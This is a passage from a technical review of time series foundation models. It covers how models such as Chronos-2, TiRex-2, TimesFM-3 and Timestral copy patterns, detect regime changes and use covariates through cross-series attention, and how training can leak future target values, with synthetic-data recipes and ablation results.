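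Transformers are well suited to this kind of copying. Researchers have found attention components in language models, called induction heads, that complete repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text, they predict B after the next A. Context parroting does the same but matches several values in a row instead of one. Zhang and Gilpin draw this parallel but did not identify such components inside a TSFM, so the evidence for copying comes from the forecasts.

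The method assumes that the process behind the series stays the same, and its forecasts can't exceed the highest past value. For the doubling series with D = 5, the closest match to the last five values is the five before them. The forecast then repeats the last five values, from 776 to 1,024, while the true series rises to 8,192. Copying also can't produce a kind of event that has never happened. It can reproduce a past promotion, but the date will be right only if similar sales preceded both promotions.

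Yu and colleagues show how copying can cause Chronos to forecast badly even on a smooth series. They gave it an oscillation that grows and then fades. Chronos matched the recent values to a stretch from the growing phase and forecast larger swings, even though the true swings were getting smaller.

TSFMs do more than copy past patterns. Chronos was more accurate than parroting on short histories, and Zhang and Gilpin suggest that it continues local trends when there is little to copy. Covariates could also make copying more useful for irregular events. If the search for a match includes the promotion calendar for the coming days, the best match before a promotion will tend to be a past stretch that also led into one.

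### Detecting a change of regime

After a lasting change, such as a new competitor opening next door, a forecaster should give less weight to older data. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, prove that a transformer can do this with its weights fixed. They consider a sequence of inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ whose relationship changes once, after step n:

yᵢ = w₁·xᵢ + noise for i ≤ n

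yᵢ = w₂·xᵢ + noise for i > n

The coefficients w₁ and w₂ and the change point n are all unknown. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is an average over the possible change points k:

ŷₜ = Σₖ αₖ mₖ

where mₖ is the forecast from a regression on the data after k, and αₖ is the probability, given the data so far, that the change happened at k. The theorem states that for any tolerance, however small, some transformer stays within it of this ideal forecast at every step.

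The proof constructs a network whose first layer computes running totals of the products needed for regression, such as xᵢyᵢ. Subtracting the total up to a possible change point k from the latest total gives the sum for the data after k. Later layers use these sums to calculate a forecast and a probability for each k, then average the forecasts, weighted by these probabilities. The number of attention heads (attention operations running in parallel) grows with the number of possible change points. If the date of the change is known, one head is enough to collect the data after it.

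The result assumes a single change, linear relationships, bounded data, and normally distributed noise and coefficients. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Dudley and colleagues provide some evidence that training can, since small transformers trained on such sequences came close to the ideal forecast. But every training sequence contained a change, always within the same range of steps. Ordinary archives may contain few changes, so a TSFM pretrained on them could learn to continue the old pattern.

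Even an ideal forecaster needs time to recognize a change. Suppose daily values vary around a known level with a standard deviation of 1, and the level may have shifted by a known amount δ. If it has, each new day adds δ²/2 on average to the log odds in favour of the shift. If the odds were initially 1,000 to 1 against, the log odds must rise by ln 1,000, or 6.9, to reach even odds. That takes about 14 days for a shift of one standard deviation and two days for a shift of three. A forecaster that adjusts gradually over those 14 days may be making the best use of its data.

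Even a model that detects changes well cannot avoid the error on the first day of an unannounced change. In the experiments by Dudley and colleagues, the error rose sharply at the change for every version of the transformer. It reached almost ten times its usual level in the versions that were not given the date of the change. The version that received the date in advance avoided most of this increase because it stopped relying on the old relationship, although it had no data yet on the new one.

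### Events that the history cannot reveal

An irregular event may be impossible to foresee from the target's history and still be predictable from other data. Let h be the history and u an outside influence on the target. The expected squared error of the best forecast from h alone is

Var(y | h) = E[ Var(y | h, u) | h ] + Var( E[y | h, u] | h )

The first term is the error that remains once the forecaster also has u, and the second is the error that u removes. In the example with an event of size 10 on 30% of days, the total error is 21. If the events are promotions and u is the promotion calendar, the calendar removes all of it. If they are burst pipes, no available covariate gives the dates in advance, and the error of 21 remains for every model.

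For many real events, a covariate may give the date of a change but not its size. The date alone can still help. When Dudley and colleagues gave a pretrained model the dates of policy changes, its error in forecasting disease cases fell by about 25% where the change mattered most.

*Position* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an "Autoregressive Blindness Bound" on forecasts that use only a system's history. When unobserved interventions drive the system, any such forecast has a minimum error that grows with the interventions' size and variability. This minimum error is the second term in the formula above. The bound applies equally to ARIMA and to a network trained on a single shop, so it supports using covariates but doesn't count against pretraining on many fields.

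### The "category error" argument

Dai and colleagues, however, argue against universal TSFMs, saying that developers have mistaken a data format for a shared subject matter. The word "apple" has a limited range of meanings in any text, and edges in images follow the same optics whether they outline a cat or a car. But a spike in a share price shares only its shape with a spike in a heart recording. They argue that a network trained on both can learn only what the fields have in common, which is mostly smoothness and repetition, and they hypothesize that it may end up as an expensive smoothing filter.

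Their formal argument concerns symmetries, changes to the data that leave its meaning intact. Multiplying a series of financial returns by a constant may preserve its pattern, but rescaling a heart recording can turn a healthy reading into a sign of disease. They argue that no useful symmetry holds across all fields, so in the worst case the data needed for accurate learning grows exponentially with the length of the series.

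They also reply to the suggestion that a network could direct each series to a specialized part of itself. The history 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 might be a share price drifting upwards or a machine approaching a set point of 10, and a network that cannot distinguish the two cases can only average their futures. The example doesn't quite work as stated, because a machine following their equation slows down from the start and would read 1, 2, 2.89, 3.68 and 4.38. With enough measurement noise, though, a short history could fit either process, so the general point holds.

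The best reply is that a pretrained model needs a way to work out from the data supplied which pattern applies, not one law for every field. Ansari and colleagues built Chronos-2 on the premise that nobody can know in advance how the variables in a new task will interact, so the model has to infer this from the context. Dudley and colleagues constructed a transformer that does this for a simple family of problems by weighing several explanations and shifting towards the one that fits. When the data do not distinguish between two futures, averaging them is the right response under squared error. Longer histories and covariates reduce that ambiguity.

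The symmetry argument is also too strict. Real series take some forms far more often than others, even though any sequence of numbers is possible. Daily and weekly cycles recur in electricity use, traffic and retail sales, and a network can benefit from learning them even if they don't appear in every series. Dai and colleagues accept this for closely related fields and favour a separate large model for each group. The evidence on the smoothing filter is mixed. Yang and colleagues found detailed information about trends and cycles in the internal vectors they examined, but the forecasts responded at less than half the expected strength.

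Both sides want forecasts to account for outside events. Dai and colleagues propose a system in which one component interprets outside information and another uses it to choose or adjust the forecasting model. Chronos-2 instead takes covariates directly into one pretrained network. To compare such designs, Dai and colleagues suggest measuring time-to-recovery, the number of steps the error takes to return to its earlier average after a sudden change. By this definition, a single lucky forecast would count as recovery, so a practical version would need to require several accurate steps in a row.

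## Networks that attend across series

A pretrained network that accepts covariates needs a way for one series to influence the forecast of another. Nearly all current TSFMs that do this use attention among series. They differ in how often information passes between series, which series can attend to which, and how known future values, such as a promotion planned for next week, influence the forecast for the same period.

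### One long sequence or alternating layers

Salesforce's original Moirai used the most direct design. It put the patches from all series into one long sequence and let any patch attend to any other. Woo and colleagues called this any-variate attention, where a variate is one series in a group. Moirai kept track of which patches belonged together by adding one learned number to the attention score for two patches from the same series and a different number for two from different series. The order in which the user listed the series therefore made no difference.

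The drawback is cost. Most later models instead alternate time attention with cross-series attention, which joins only patches that occupy the same position in different series. With V series of L patches each, the numbers of pairs to compare are

flattened: (V × L)²

alternating: V × L² + L × V²

If 20 series each have 8,192 time steps, at 32 steps per patch, each series has 256 patches. The flattened sequence then has 5,120 patches and 26.2 million pairs. Alternating layers use 1.31 million pairs along time and 0.10 million across series. The total is about 1.4 million, roughly a nineteenth of the number for the flattened sequence, and cross-series attention accounts for only 7% of it.

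In *TiRex-2*, Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026) trace the alternating design to Crossformer and add that flattening leaves less room for the history of each series. Alternating layers lose the direct link that flattening provides between, say, this month's sales and last month's customer counts. That information has to pass through two layers, one that moves it along time and one that moves it across series.

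### Groups of series in Chronos-2

Chronos-2 processes series in batches, and one batch can hold several unrelated forecasting tasks. Suppose shop A supplies sales, customer counts, promotions and holidays, while shop B supplies sales and promotions. The software labels the six series with group identifiers:

1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2

It builds a six-by-six grid from these, the attention mask, with 0 where two series share an identifier and minus infinity where they don't. The network adds the grid to its attention scores before taking exponentials, so every pair from different shops gets a weight of exactly zero, which leaves 20 of the 36 pairs.

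Within a group, the cross-series layer, which Ansari and colleagues call group attention, updates each patch like this (leaving out normalization and parallel heads):

h′(i, p) = h(i, p) + Σⱼ a(i, j, p) v(j, p)

Here h(i, p) is the vector for series i at patch position p, v(j, p) is a learned transformation of series j's vector at the same position, and the weights a(i, j, p) sum to one over the series in the group.

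Time attention needs position information because patches come in a fixed order. Chronos-2 gives group attention no position information because the series in a group have no order; customer counts, for example, do not come before or after promotions. Rearranging the columns of the user's table therefore leaves the forecast unchanged.

Chronos-2 receives future values for promotions and holidays, while the future values of sales and customer counts are left blank and marked as unknown. The input has no other label for a series' role. The network therefore processes customer counts as a second target alongside sales and forecasts them too, and the software discards that forecast.

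These layers let a planned promotion affect the forecast. In the history, group attention mixes past promotions into the vectors for past sales. In the forecast period, it mixes the planned promotion into the still blank vector for future sales. Time attention can then match that future patch with earlier sales patches that also had a promotion, and base the forecast on them. This would be a covariate-aware version of the copying that Zhang and Gilpin described. The design makes this possible but does not prove that the trained weights work this way.

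Chronos-2 converts categories such as store type or kind of promotion into numbers before passing them to the network. With a single target, it uses target encoding, which replaces each category with a number based on the target values that went with it. If sales averaged 110 on "clearance" days and 52 on ordinary days, the network receives numbers close to 110 and 52. With several targets there is no single average, so Chronos-2 numbers the categories 1, 2, 3 and so on, which imposes an order they may not have.

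Twenty branches can also share one identifier, so that the forecast for a new branch with a short history can use data from the others. If a user puts a whole batch into one group, a branch's forecast can depend on which other series are in the batch. If every series gets its own identifier, the same weights run in univariate mode.

### Getting known future values into a causal network

Time attention in Chronos-2 runs in both directions, which is safe because the input excludes future sales. However, as Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Timestral*, each training example then covers forecasts from only one date. Most competing models use causal time attention, in which a patch can attend only to itself and earlier patches. The output at each position can then forecast the next patch, so a single pass over 256 patches gives 255 forecasts to learn from.

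Cross-series attention joins only patches at the same position, and causal attention excludes later positions. This creates a problem for known-future covariates. For example, the output at position 10 forecasts sales in patch 11, but the promotions for patch 11 are at position 11 in the promotion series. The network would therefore forecast those sales without the promotion data unless some special arrangement supplied it.

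Google's 330-million-parameter TimesFM-3 solves this with lookahead tokens (Jain and Sen, 2026). For a known-future covariate such as promotions, the token at position 10 contains patch 10 joined to the patches that follow it. The model's ordinary cross-series attention lets every series attend to every other at the same position, so the sales token at position 10 can use information about coming promotions. Future sales still cannot reach an earlier position, because time attention is causal for all series and the lookahead tokens contain only covariate values.

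Earlier versions of TimesFM forecast one patch at a time and fed each forecast back in as if it were data, so errors could build up. TimesFM-3 forecasts the whole horizon in one pass. It is trained with contiguous patch masking, a method from TiRex that blanks out runs of consecutive patches so that the network learns to forecast several patches beyond the last visible one. To forecast 96 days, the software appends three blank 32-day patches to the sales history and leaves the promotions for those days visible.

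CITRAS-FM (Yamaguchi, Suemitsu and colleagues, 2026), a small model from Hitachi with 7 million parameters and patches of 24 steps, uses a method called shifted attention. Before the cross-series layer, the model drops the first token of each known-future covariate and shifts the rest one position earlier. In a sales forecast, the sales token at position 10 can then attend to sales and customer counts from patch 10 and promotions from patch 11. Dropping the first token loses little information because time attention has already carried its contents into later tokens. For horizons longer than one patch, CITRAS-FM still feeds its own forecasts back in as input.

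When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the shift, the skill score fell from 39.0% to 36.4% on the 42 fev-bench tasks with covariates, but by only 0.3 points on the 32 tasks with a single target and no covariates. A larger loss on tasks with covariates is expected. But they note that the version without the shift could not use known covariates, so the test measures how much the coming patch's covariates help this model. It does not show whether shifting works better than lookahead tokens.

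### How future sales can leak into training

In t0, known-future covariates attend in both directions along time, while targets and past-only covariates attend only backwards. The promotion token at position 10 can therefore get information about patch 11 by attending to the promotion token at position 11. The layers repeat in groups of two time layers and one cross-series layer, so t0-alpha has 16 time layers and 8 cross-series layers.

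Reading promotions backwards in time is harmless as long as the promotion tokens contain only promotions. Suppose, however, that every series could read every other. During training the input includes the later sales as well, and the sales of patch 11 could travel to position 10 in three steps:

1. In a cross-series layer, the promotion token at position 11 reads the sales token at position 11.
2. In the next time layer, the promotion token at position 10 reads the promotion token at position 11.
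3. In the next cross-series layer, the sales token at position 10 reads the promotion token at position 10.

The sales token at position 10 now contains the sales it has to forecast. The network could reduce its training loss by copying them, but it would then forecast badly in real use, where future sales are unknown. Meyer and colleagues call this a two-hop leak because the sales information in the promotion token moves back in time and then across to the target.

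Blocking any one of the steps prevents this leak. t0 blocks step 1 with asymmetric attention, so sales and customer counts can attend to promotions, but promotions cannot attend to them. TimesFM-3 blocks step 2 because its promotions never attend to later tokens. Chronos-2 allows all three steps, but the future sales are blank, so there is nothing to leak.

TiRex-2, from Johannes Kepler University Linz and the company NXAI, also reads known-future covariates in both directions and uses an asymmetric mask. To prove that the mask works, Podest and colleagues show that two statements hold at the input and after every layer: no sales token depends on later sales, and no covariate token depends on sales at all. A time layer preserves both because sales tokens read only earlier sales and covariate tokens read only their own series. A cross-series layer preserves both because sales tokens read only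 covariates, which contain no sales information, and sales at their own position, while covariate tokens read only covariates.

The leak also makes forecasts worse in practice. When Podest and colleagues trained TiRex-2 without the asymmetric mask, its skill score on fev-bench fell by 4.4 points overall and by 8.1 points on tasks with known-future covariates.

Their proof covers only the targets, and the mask still allows a similar leak from past-only covariates. In TiRex-2, promotion tokens can attend to customer counts. During training, the customer counts of patch 11 can pass into the promotion token at position 11, then into the promotion token at position 10, and from there to sales. Because customer counts track sales closely, the network could learn to rely on information it will not have when forecasting. t0 and Mistral's Timestral prevent this by letting known-future covariates attend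 only to each other.

How much this leak matters is unclear. TiRex-2 trails Chronos-2 by 4.8 skill points on the 12 fev-bench tasks that have both kinds of covariate, compared with 2.9 points on tasks with known-future covariates alone. It leads on tasks with past-only covariates alone. A leak would produce this pattern, but 12 tasks are few and the models differ in many other ways. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) introduces the ci-proto family of models, which uses the same mask. The largest ci-proto model has the best fev-bench scores of any TSFM in the comparison, so the remaining leak cannot be a serious handicap on that benchmark.

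### Which parts of TiRex-2 matter

An ablation removes or replaces one component of a model to see how much it contributed. Podest and colleagues ran the most informative ablations for this kind of network, with up to six training runs per version. The full model has a skill score of 45.5% on all of fev-bench and 45.2% on the tasks with known-future covariates.

| Change to TiRex-2 | All 100 tasks | Tasks with known-future covariates |
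|---|---|---|
| No attention across series | −9.7 | −18.7 |
| No asymmetric mask | −4.4 | −8.1 |
| No known-future covariates | −1.9 | −6.6 |
| Known-future covariates read forwards only | −1.4 | −4.6 |
| One type of recurrent layer instead of two | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The 9.7 points in the top row overstate what cross-series attention adds, because TiRex-2 without it is a weak baseline. That version scores about 35.8%, while the original TiRex, which processes one series at a time, scores 42.6% on the same benchmark. One possible reason is that the version without cross-series attention was trained largely on series that depend on one another, but could not use the series that were driving the others.

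In the rows on known-future covariates, withholding the future values lowers performance by 6.6 points, and supplying them but reading them only forwards in time lowers it by 4.6. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the network the covariates for the patch it is about to forecast, as CITRAS-FM's shift also does.

On GIFT-Eval, by contrast, removing cross-series attention raised TiRex-2's MASE by only 0.002, less than the variation between training runs.

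TiRex-2 and ci-proto also show that attention over time is optional. TiRex-2 uses a recurrent network, xLSTM, which carries a fixed-size memory from one patch to the next. Since no sales token depends on later sales, the memory stays valid when new data arrive. With a history of about a million steps, TiRex-2 took 15.5 milliseconds to process one new patch. Chronos-2 took 28.4 seconds because it had to reread the entire history, which was far longer than the 8,192 steps it is designed for. For a single series without covariates, TiRex-2 skips the cross-series layers and uses 38.4 million of its 82.5 million parameters. ci-proto replaces xLSTM with Mamba-3, a recurrent design that can process many patches in parallel during training. Both models still use attention across series, which vary in number and have no natural order.

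### How often series exchange information

Developers have made very different choices about how many layers to devote to other series.

| Model | Steps per patch | Along time | Across series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 16 | Attention in both directions | After every time layer |
| TiRex-2 | 32 | Recurrent network | After every time layer |
| TimesFM-3 | 32 | Causal attention | Alternating with time layers |
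| t0-alpha | 32 | Causal attention | After every two time layers |
| CITRAS-FM | 24 | Causal attention | After every three time layers |
| Timestral | 32 | Causal attention | In every fourth block |
| Toto 2.0 | 32 | Causal attention | In the last layer only |

Toto 2.0, from the monitoring company Datadog, is the only model here whose developers searched for the best placement of cross-series attention. In *Toto 2.0*, they trained a 12-layer version with 10 million parameters and tried cross-series attention in every second, third, fourth, sixth or twelfth layer. The best configuration had it only in the last layer. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026), which uses a small copy of the model for other experiments, also describes the model as having 11 time layers and one cross-series layer.

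This is weak evidence that one exchange is enough. The search scored each configuration by its error on GIFT-Eval's validation data, and the TiRex-2 ablation suggests that cross-series attention hardly affects results on this benchmark. Such a search will tend to favour more time attention, which helps most with single series. The same search on tasks with strong covariates could well give a different result.

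Timestral uses sparser cross-series attention, and its largest version ranked first on fev-bench, GIFT-Eval and a newer benchmark, TIME, when Mistral released it in October 2026. These rankings compare complete models trained on different data, so they don't show whether cross-series attention works better in every fourth block than in every second one.

### Separate tokens for forecasts in Timestral

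Using contiguous patch masking to train a network on longer forecasts leaves gaps in the histories it learns from. Suppose the training history has patches 0 to 6, and the developers want to train the network to forecast patch 3 from patches 0 and 1. They have to mask patch 2, which is then also missing when the network forecasts patches 4, 5 and 6, although in real use it would be known by then.

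Timestral avoids this with a method that Petralia and colleagues call decoupled horizon forecasting. During training, patch 2 has two tokens. Its context token contains the observed values, and its prediction token starts as a learned placeholder that contains only a position in time. The software divides the series into forecast blocks of random length. A prediction token attends to the context tokens from before its block and the earlier prediction tokens within the block. Context tokens never attend to prediction tokens. The network can therefore forecast patch 2 without using its values, while forecasts in later blocks can still use them in the same pass.

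The method also lets Timestral distinguish a gap in the data from a future value. With contiguous patch masking, a patch that is missing because a sensor failed looks the same as a patch to be forecast. The method uses about twice as many tokens during training. Forecasting uses only one block, which covers up to 1,024 steps in a single pass.

Timestral applies cross-series attention separately among context tokens and among prediction tokens. Known-future covariates also have context tokens over the forecast period, and these can attend over the entire window. Past-only covariates cannot attend to the targets, which Petralia and colleagues describe as a modelling choice that isn't needed to prevent leakage. This restriction treats the covariates as external to the system, which suits weather, since it doesn't depend on a shop's sales, but fits customer counts less well.

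During training, Timestral randomly turns some series in a group into covariates. It does not label tokens by role, whereas t0 adds a learned label to each one. In Timestral, a series' role affects only how it is scaled and what it can attend to. Processing time grows with the number of series, but less than proportionally. A group of 32 targets takes 7 to 15 times as long as a single series, depending on model size. One target with seven known-future covariates takes nearly twice as long as eight targets.

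In *Introducing Timestral* (2026), Mistral says that Timestral takes categorical covariates, such as "running", "idle" and "under maintenance", directly, without numbering them. In the technical report, however, the layer that turns patches into tokens accepts only numbers and markers for missing values, so an earlier step must convert the categories. That step could create a separate on/off series for each machine state, and Timestral leaves on/off series unscaled. This matters for rare events, because standardizing a flag that is on for 1% of days would put its two values about ten standard deviations apart. TiRex-2 also leaves on/off series unscaled, but removing the exception changed its skill score by only about 0.1 points.

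### A 14-step lead and 32-step patches

All these models except the original Moirai let series exchange information only between patches at the same position. But the values of a leading indicator rarely all fall in the same patch as the values they help predict. Suppose enquiries on a shop's website lead its sales by exactly 14 days, and the network reads daily data in patches of 32 days. The history covers 320 days, or 10 patches, and the task is to forecast patch 11 (days 321 to 352).

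Enquiries on days 307 to 320 determine sales on days 321 to 334. These enquiries are all in patch 10. In a causal network, the sales token at position 10 produces the forecast for patch 11, so one cross-series layer is enough to give it the enquiries it needs. Sales on the remaining 18 days of patch 11 depend on enquiries made after day 320, which are not yet available.

The harder part is working out from the history that the lead is 14 days. Within patch 10, the relationship is spread over two patches of enquiries:

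| Sales in patch 10 | Enquiries that drove them | Position of those enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Days 289–302 | Days 275–288 | Patch 9 |
| Days 303–320 | Days 289–306 | Patch 10 |

For the last 18 days of the patch, the enquiries and the sales they lead to share a position, so the network can compare them directly. For the first 14 days, information about the enquiries has to move from patch 9 to patch 10. A time layer can carry it forward within the enquiry series before a cross-series layer passes it to sales, or a cross-series layer can pass it to sales at position 9 before a time layer carries it forward. Chronos-2 makes its forecasts from tokens in the forecast period, so information about even the latest enquiries has to move forward one position, which again takes one layer of each kind.

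Two layers are a small part of a network such as t0-alpha, which has 24. Toto 2.0 is more constrained because its only cross-series layer comes last. The enquiry tokens have to summarize their own past before they can be combined with information from sales, and the network has to compute the lead within that final layer.

Patches also obscure the lead. The position information in t0's time attention counts whole patches, so a shift of 14 days is represented only inside the vectors. The network has to convert a vector that summarizes 32 days of enquiries into an effect that starts 14 days later and runs into the next patch, and a lead of 15 days requires a slightly different conversion. A regression would need only one coefficient, on enquiries 14 days earlier. Flattening would remove the need to pass information through a second layer, but the network would still have to handle the shift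 inside the patch.

A user who already knows the lead can avoid the problem by moving the enquiry column 14 days forward. Cause and effect then fall on the same day, and the enquiry column has known values for the first 14 days of the forecast period.

These routes follow directly from the published designs. Experiments also show that a network with same-position attention can use a delayed relationship. Podest and colleagues simulated a target that responds to a covariate after a delay. With a history of about 2,000 steps, adding the covariate reduced mean absolute error from 2.11 to 0.77 in Chronos-2 and from 2.11 to 0.96 in TiRex-2.

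Patch alignment may be a major reason why TSFMs make little use of leading indicators, but this is only a conjecture, and one result counts against a simple version of it. Podest and colleagues gave TiRex-2 and Chronos-2 a noisy copy of the target as a covariate and shifted the copy in time by varying amounts. TiRex-2 still benefited from the covariate at shifts where Chronos-2 did not. Both models join only patches at the same position, and TiRex-2's patches are twice as long, so it should have done worse if long patches were the main obstacle. Its training data, its recurrent memory or some other difference must have outweighed any effect of the longer patches.

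Small gains may also have simpler explanations. With a lead of 14 days and a horizon of 96, the enquiries already made directly inform only 15% of the forecast days, so even a perfect network would show a modest improvement on average. The training data may also have contained few delayed relationships. To isolate the effect of alignment, one could train copies of a single network that differ only in patch length, or in whether cross-series attention can reach neighbouring positions, and then measure the gain from covariates with leads of 1 to 64 steps. If alignment matters, a network with 32-step patches should gain less at a lead of 14 than at a lead of 32, where each patch of the covariate corresponds to exactly one patch of the target.

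## Synthetic training data with related series

Few series in real archives contain information about one another, so developers impose such relationships on ordinary series. Ansari and colleagues used only synthetic data to train Chronos-2 on tasks with covariates or several targets.

### How Chronos-2's generator works

The generator starts with independent series from four sources. KernelSynth draws random curves by combining simple patterns such as lines and cycles. TSI combines a random trend, a seasonal pattern and irregular movements. The other two sources simulate models with random parameters. One uses autoregression, and the other uses exponential smoothing, which gives older values steadily less weight.

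The next step couples these series. In the small example below, u is a two-day cycle and v is zero apart from one spike.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| v | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p = u + 2v | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| q = u − v | 2 | 4 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| s = u + 2 × (v two days earlier) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The series p and q come from multiplying u and v by a mixing matrix with rows (1, 2) and (1, −1). This coupling is instantaneous, so the spike reaches both p and q on day 3. A lagged edge connects v to s with a two-day delay and a weight of 2.

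Suppose p is the target, q is a known-future covariate, and the forecast starts after day 2. The right forecast for day 3 is 8, because p = 3u − 2q and q will be −1 that day, whereas the history of p alone suggests 2. If the target is s, v is useful even as a past-only covariate, because its spike on day 3 signals the jump in s on day 5.

The synthetic data encourage in-context learning because the network never receives the matrix or the edge and has to infer them from earlier spikes in a longer history. Memorizing the weights would not help, since they differ between training examples.

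Ansari and colleagues' generator makes groups of 2 to 32 related series. It creates linear relationships with dense matrices, sparse matrices, matrices of signs, and matrices that add series into totals, as when sales at individual shops add up to regional sales. To create nonlinear relationships, it replaces the matrix with small random neural networks.

For delayed relationships, the generator picks some series as outside influences that affect the others but are not affected by them. It then draws a sparse set of edges across series and time steps, with random weights, which define a vector autoregression. With the original series as inputs, this has the form

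x(t) = A₁x(t−1) + … + Aₖx(t−k) + u(t)

where x(t) contains the coupled series, u(t) the original ones, and each matrix A the edge weights for one delay. Most entries are zero. Random recurrent networks provide nonlinear versions.

The final collection has about 7 million groups with delayed relationships and 5 million with instantaneous ones, each 2,048 steps long. Training also uses about 50 million real and 10 million synthetic univariate series, but half of the training tasks are multivariate.

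Other developers vary this recipe. *Dynamic Linear Coregionalization for Realistic Synthetic Multivariate Time Series* (2026) describes TimePFN (2025) as extending the original Chronos generator to correlated series. The paper itself proposes relationships that change over time, whereas a fixed mixing matrix keeps them constant. *TS-ICL* (2026) connects real or synthetic series through random causal graphs. *Falcon-X* (2026) also groups real univariate series by similarity. This should produce more closely related groups than Moirai's random ones, but similar series may share only a cycle that is already visible in each one's own history.

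### Designed effects and the training schedule in t0

Meyer and colleagues generate one of t0-alpha's two synthetic collections with covariates from random causal graphs in which each node is a time series. They randomly make each node a target, a past-only covariate or a known-future covariate, which can produce unrealistic tasks. In the example above, v could be the target and s a known-future covariate, so the value of s on day 5 would reveal v on day 3. A real user would rarely know the future values of a series that the target affects.

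The effects in the other collection are designed by hand. They include closures and other level shifts, spikes, covariates that modify each other's effects, and responses that come before or after a change in the covariate. A response can come first when people anticipate an event, as when shoppers delay purchases until a sale they know about. The collection also contains decoys, which are covariates that carry no information about the target. Decoys encourage the network to determine whether a covariate is relevant before using it.

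Training starts mostly with single series. The two covariate collections supply 10% of draws for the first 40,000 training steps, 20% for the next 40,000 and 40% for the last 70,000, an average of 27% over the whole run. Each collection is drawn from in proportion to its number of series. The causal-graph collection has ten times as many series as the hand-designed one, so hand-designed effects make up only about 2.5% of all draws.

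Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the schedule assumes using covariates is harder than forecasting single series, and that a network learns to use them more easily once it can forecast single series. This is plausible, but t0-alpha's benchmark scores cannot confirm it, because they also depend on the architecture and the rest of the training data. Chronos-2 samples univariate and multivariate tasks equally, and *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) uses a fixed 50% share of multivariate series with covariates. Testing the assumption would require training the same network twice on the same data, once with a rising share of series with covariates and once with a constant share.

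### Covariates made from the target

CovSynth, the method Yamaguchi and colleagues developed for CITRAS-FM, creates covariates for real series that have none. It splits a target into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a residual, which is the part that neither of the other two explains. Suppose a shop sells 96 units on a promotion Friday, with 58 from the trend, 4 from the weekly pattern and a residual of 34. CovSynth can turn the residual into three kinds of covariate:

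- An event covariate is a series of zeros and ones, based on whether the residual passes a threshold. On this Friday it would resemble a promotion flag, even if nobody recorded the promotion.
- A long-term covariate mixes the residual with the trend, to imitate influences such as economic indicators.
- A periodic covariate mixes the residual with the seasonal pattern, to imitate influences such as sunlight on solar output.

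Each training example can have up to five past-only and five known-future covariates, with random thresholds, mixing weights and noise. The method keeps the irregularities of real targets, but the relationships are artificial. Every covariate is derived from the target, so only added noise can make one irrelevant. The published recipe also has no step that shifts covariates in time. A recording error in the target can become an "event" that a covariate appears to predict.

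*Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting with Covariates via In-Context Learning* (2025) had already used a related method, Informative Covariate Augmentation, to train the COSMIC model using only data without covariates. COSMIC ranked first on 9 of 11 datasets in the paper's probabilistic forecasting tests with covariates. However, on the 42 fev-bench tasks with covariates, Yamaguchi and colleagues list a skill score of 36.0% for COSMIC and 38.7% for TiRex, which ignores covariates. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about the augmentation's effect.

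### What the ablations show

The most direct evidence comes from retraining the same network on different data. Ansari and colleagues did this for Chronos-2, using only the first of its two training stages. These are the skill scores for quantile forecasts:

| Version of Chronos-2 | fev-bench | GIFT-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| All training data | 46.9% | 50.1% |
| No delayed relationships | 45.9% | 49.3% |
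| No instantaneous relationships | 44.9% | 48.6% |
| Synthetic data only | 44.9% | 49.1% |
| Real data only | 41.9% | 48.4% |
| All training data, no attention across series | 43.6% | 49.0% |

Training on real data alone, which is all univariate, lowers the fev-bench score by 5 points. This drop overstates the contribution of the synthetic relationships, because this version loses the 10 million synthetic univariate series as well as every multivariate example. No version removes all the multivariate data and nothing else.

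The version in the last row has the same training data as the full model but cannot pass information between series, and it scores 3.3 points lower. This suggests that about two thirds of the 5-point loss comes from losing the relationships between series, and the rest from less varied examples of single series. The split is approximate because this version differs from the one that lost 5 points in both data and architecture.

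Removing instantaneous relationships lowered the fev-bench score by 2 points, while removing delayed ones lowered it by 1. Ansari and colleagues attribute this difference to the benchmark's many tasks with known-future covariates, which usually affect the target at the same time step. The 1-point loss is similar in size to the effect of ordinary training choices. Tripling the learning rate lowered the score by 0.8 points, and cutting it to a tenth lowered it by 1.4. The evidence that delayed examples help is therefore weak, at least for this benchmark.

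The synthetic-only version of Chronos-2 keeps all the multivariate examples and loses only the real univariate series, yet its fev-bench score falls by 2 points. This indicates that real series still help, though Ansari and colleagues suggested in their first report on the model that, with further research, effective pretraining may not need real data.

Yamaguchi and colleagues retrained CITRAS-FM without CovSynth. The skill score on fev-bench tasks with covariates fell from 39.0% to 37.2%, while the score on tasks with a single target and no covariates rose from 31.3% to 32.0%. CovSynth therefore improves the use of covariates but appears to make univariate forecasts slightly worse, perhaps because such a small network has little spare capacity. Both versions also trained on groups of up to 15 series from a causal-model generator, so the 1.8-point drop on covariate tasks measures the effect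 of adding CovSynth to data that already contained related series.

These results suggest that earlier models made little use of covariates partly because their training had not taught them how. Adding examples of relationships to the training data improved forecasts on real data when the architecture was held fixed. The only evidence for t0-alpha's decoys, designed effects and rising schedule is that the finished model works. *SynForecast* (2026) provides 32 generators grouped into families so that researchers can remove one family at a time, but its experiments use data from the M4 competition, which has no covariates.

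### Real and synthetic relationships compared

In *RMISC*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether real multivariate data work better than synthetic data. They assembled about 200 public datasets with 142 billion values, and built a synthetic collection using the Chronos-2 recipe because Amazon has not released the original. They trained four models on every combination of real univariate, synthetic multivariate and real multivariate data, then tested them on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, excluding the datasets that overlapped with the training data.

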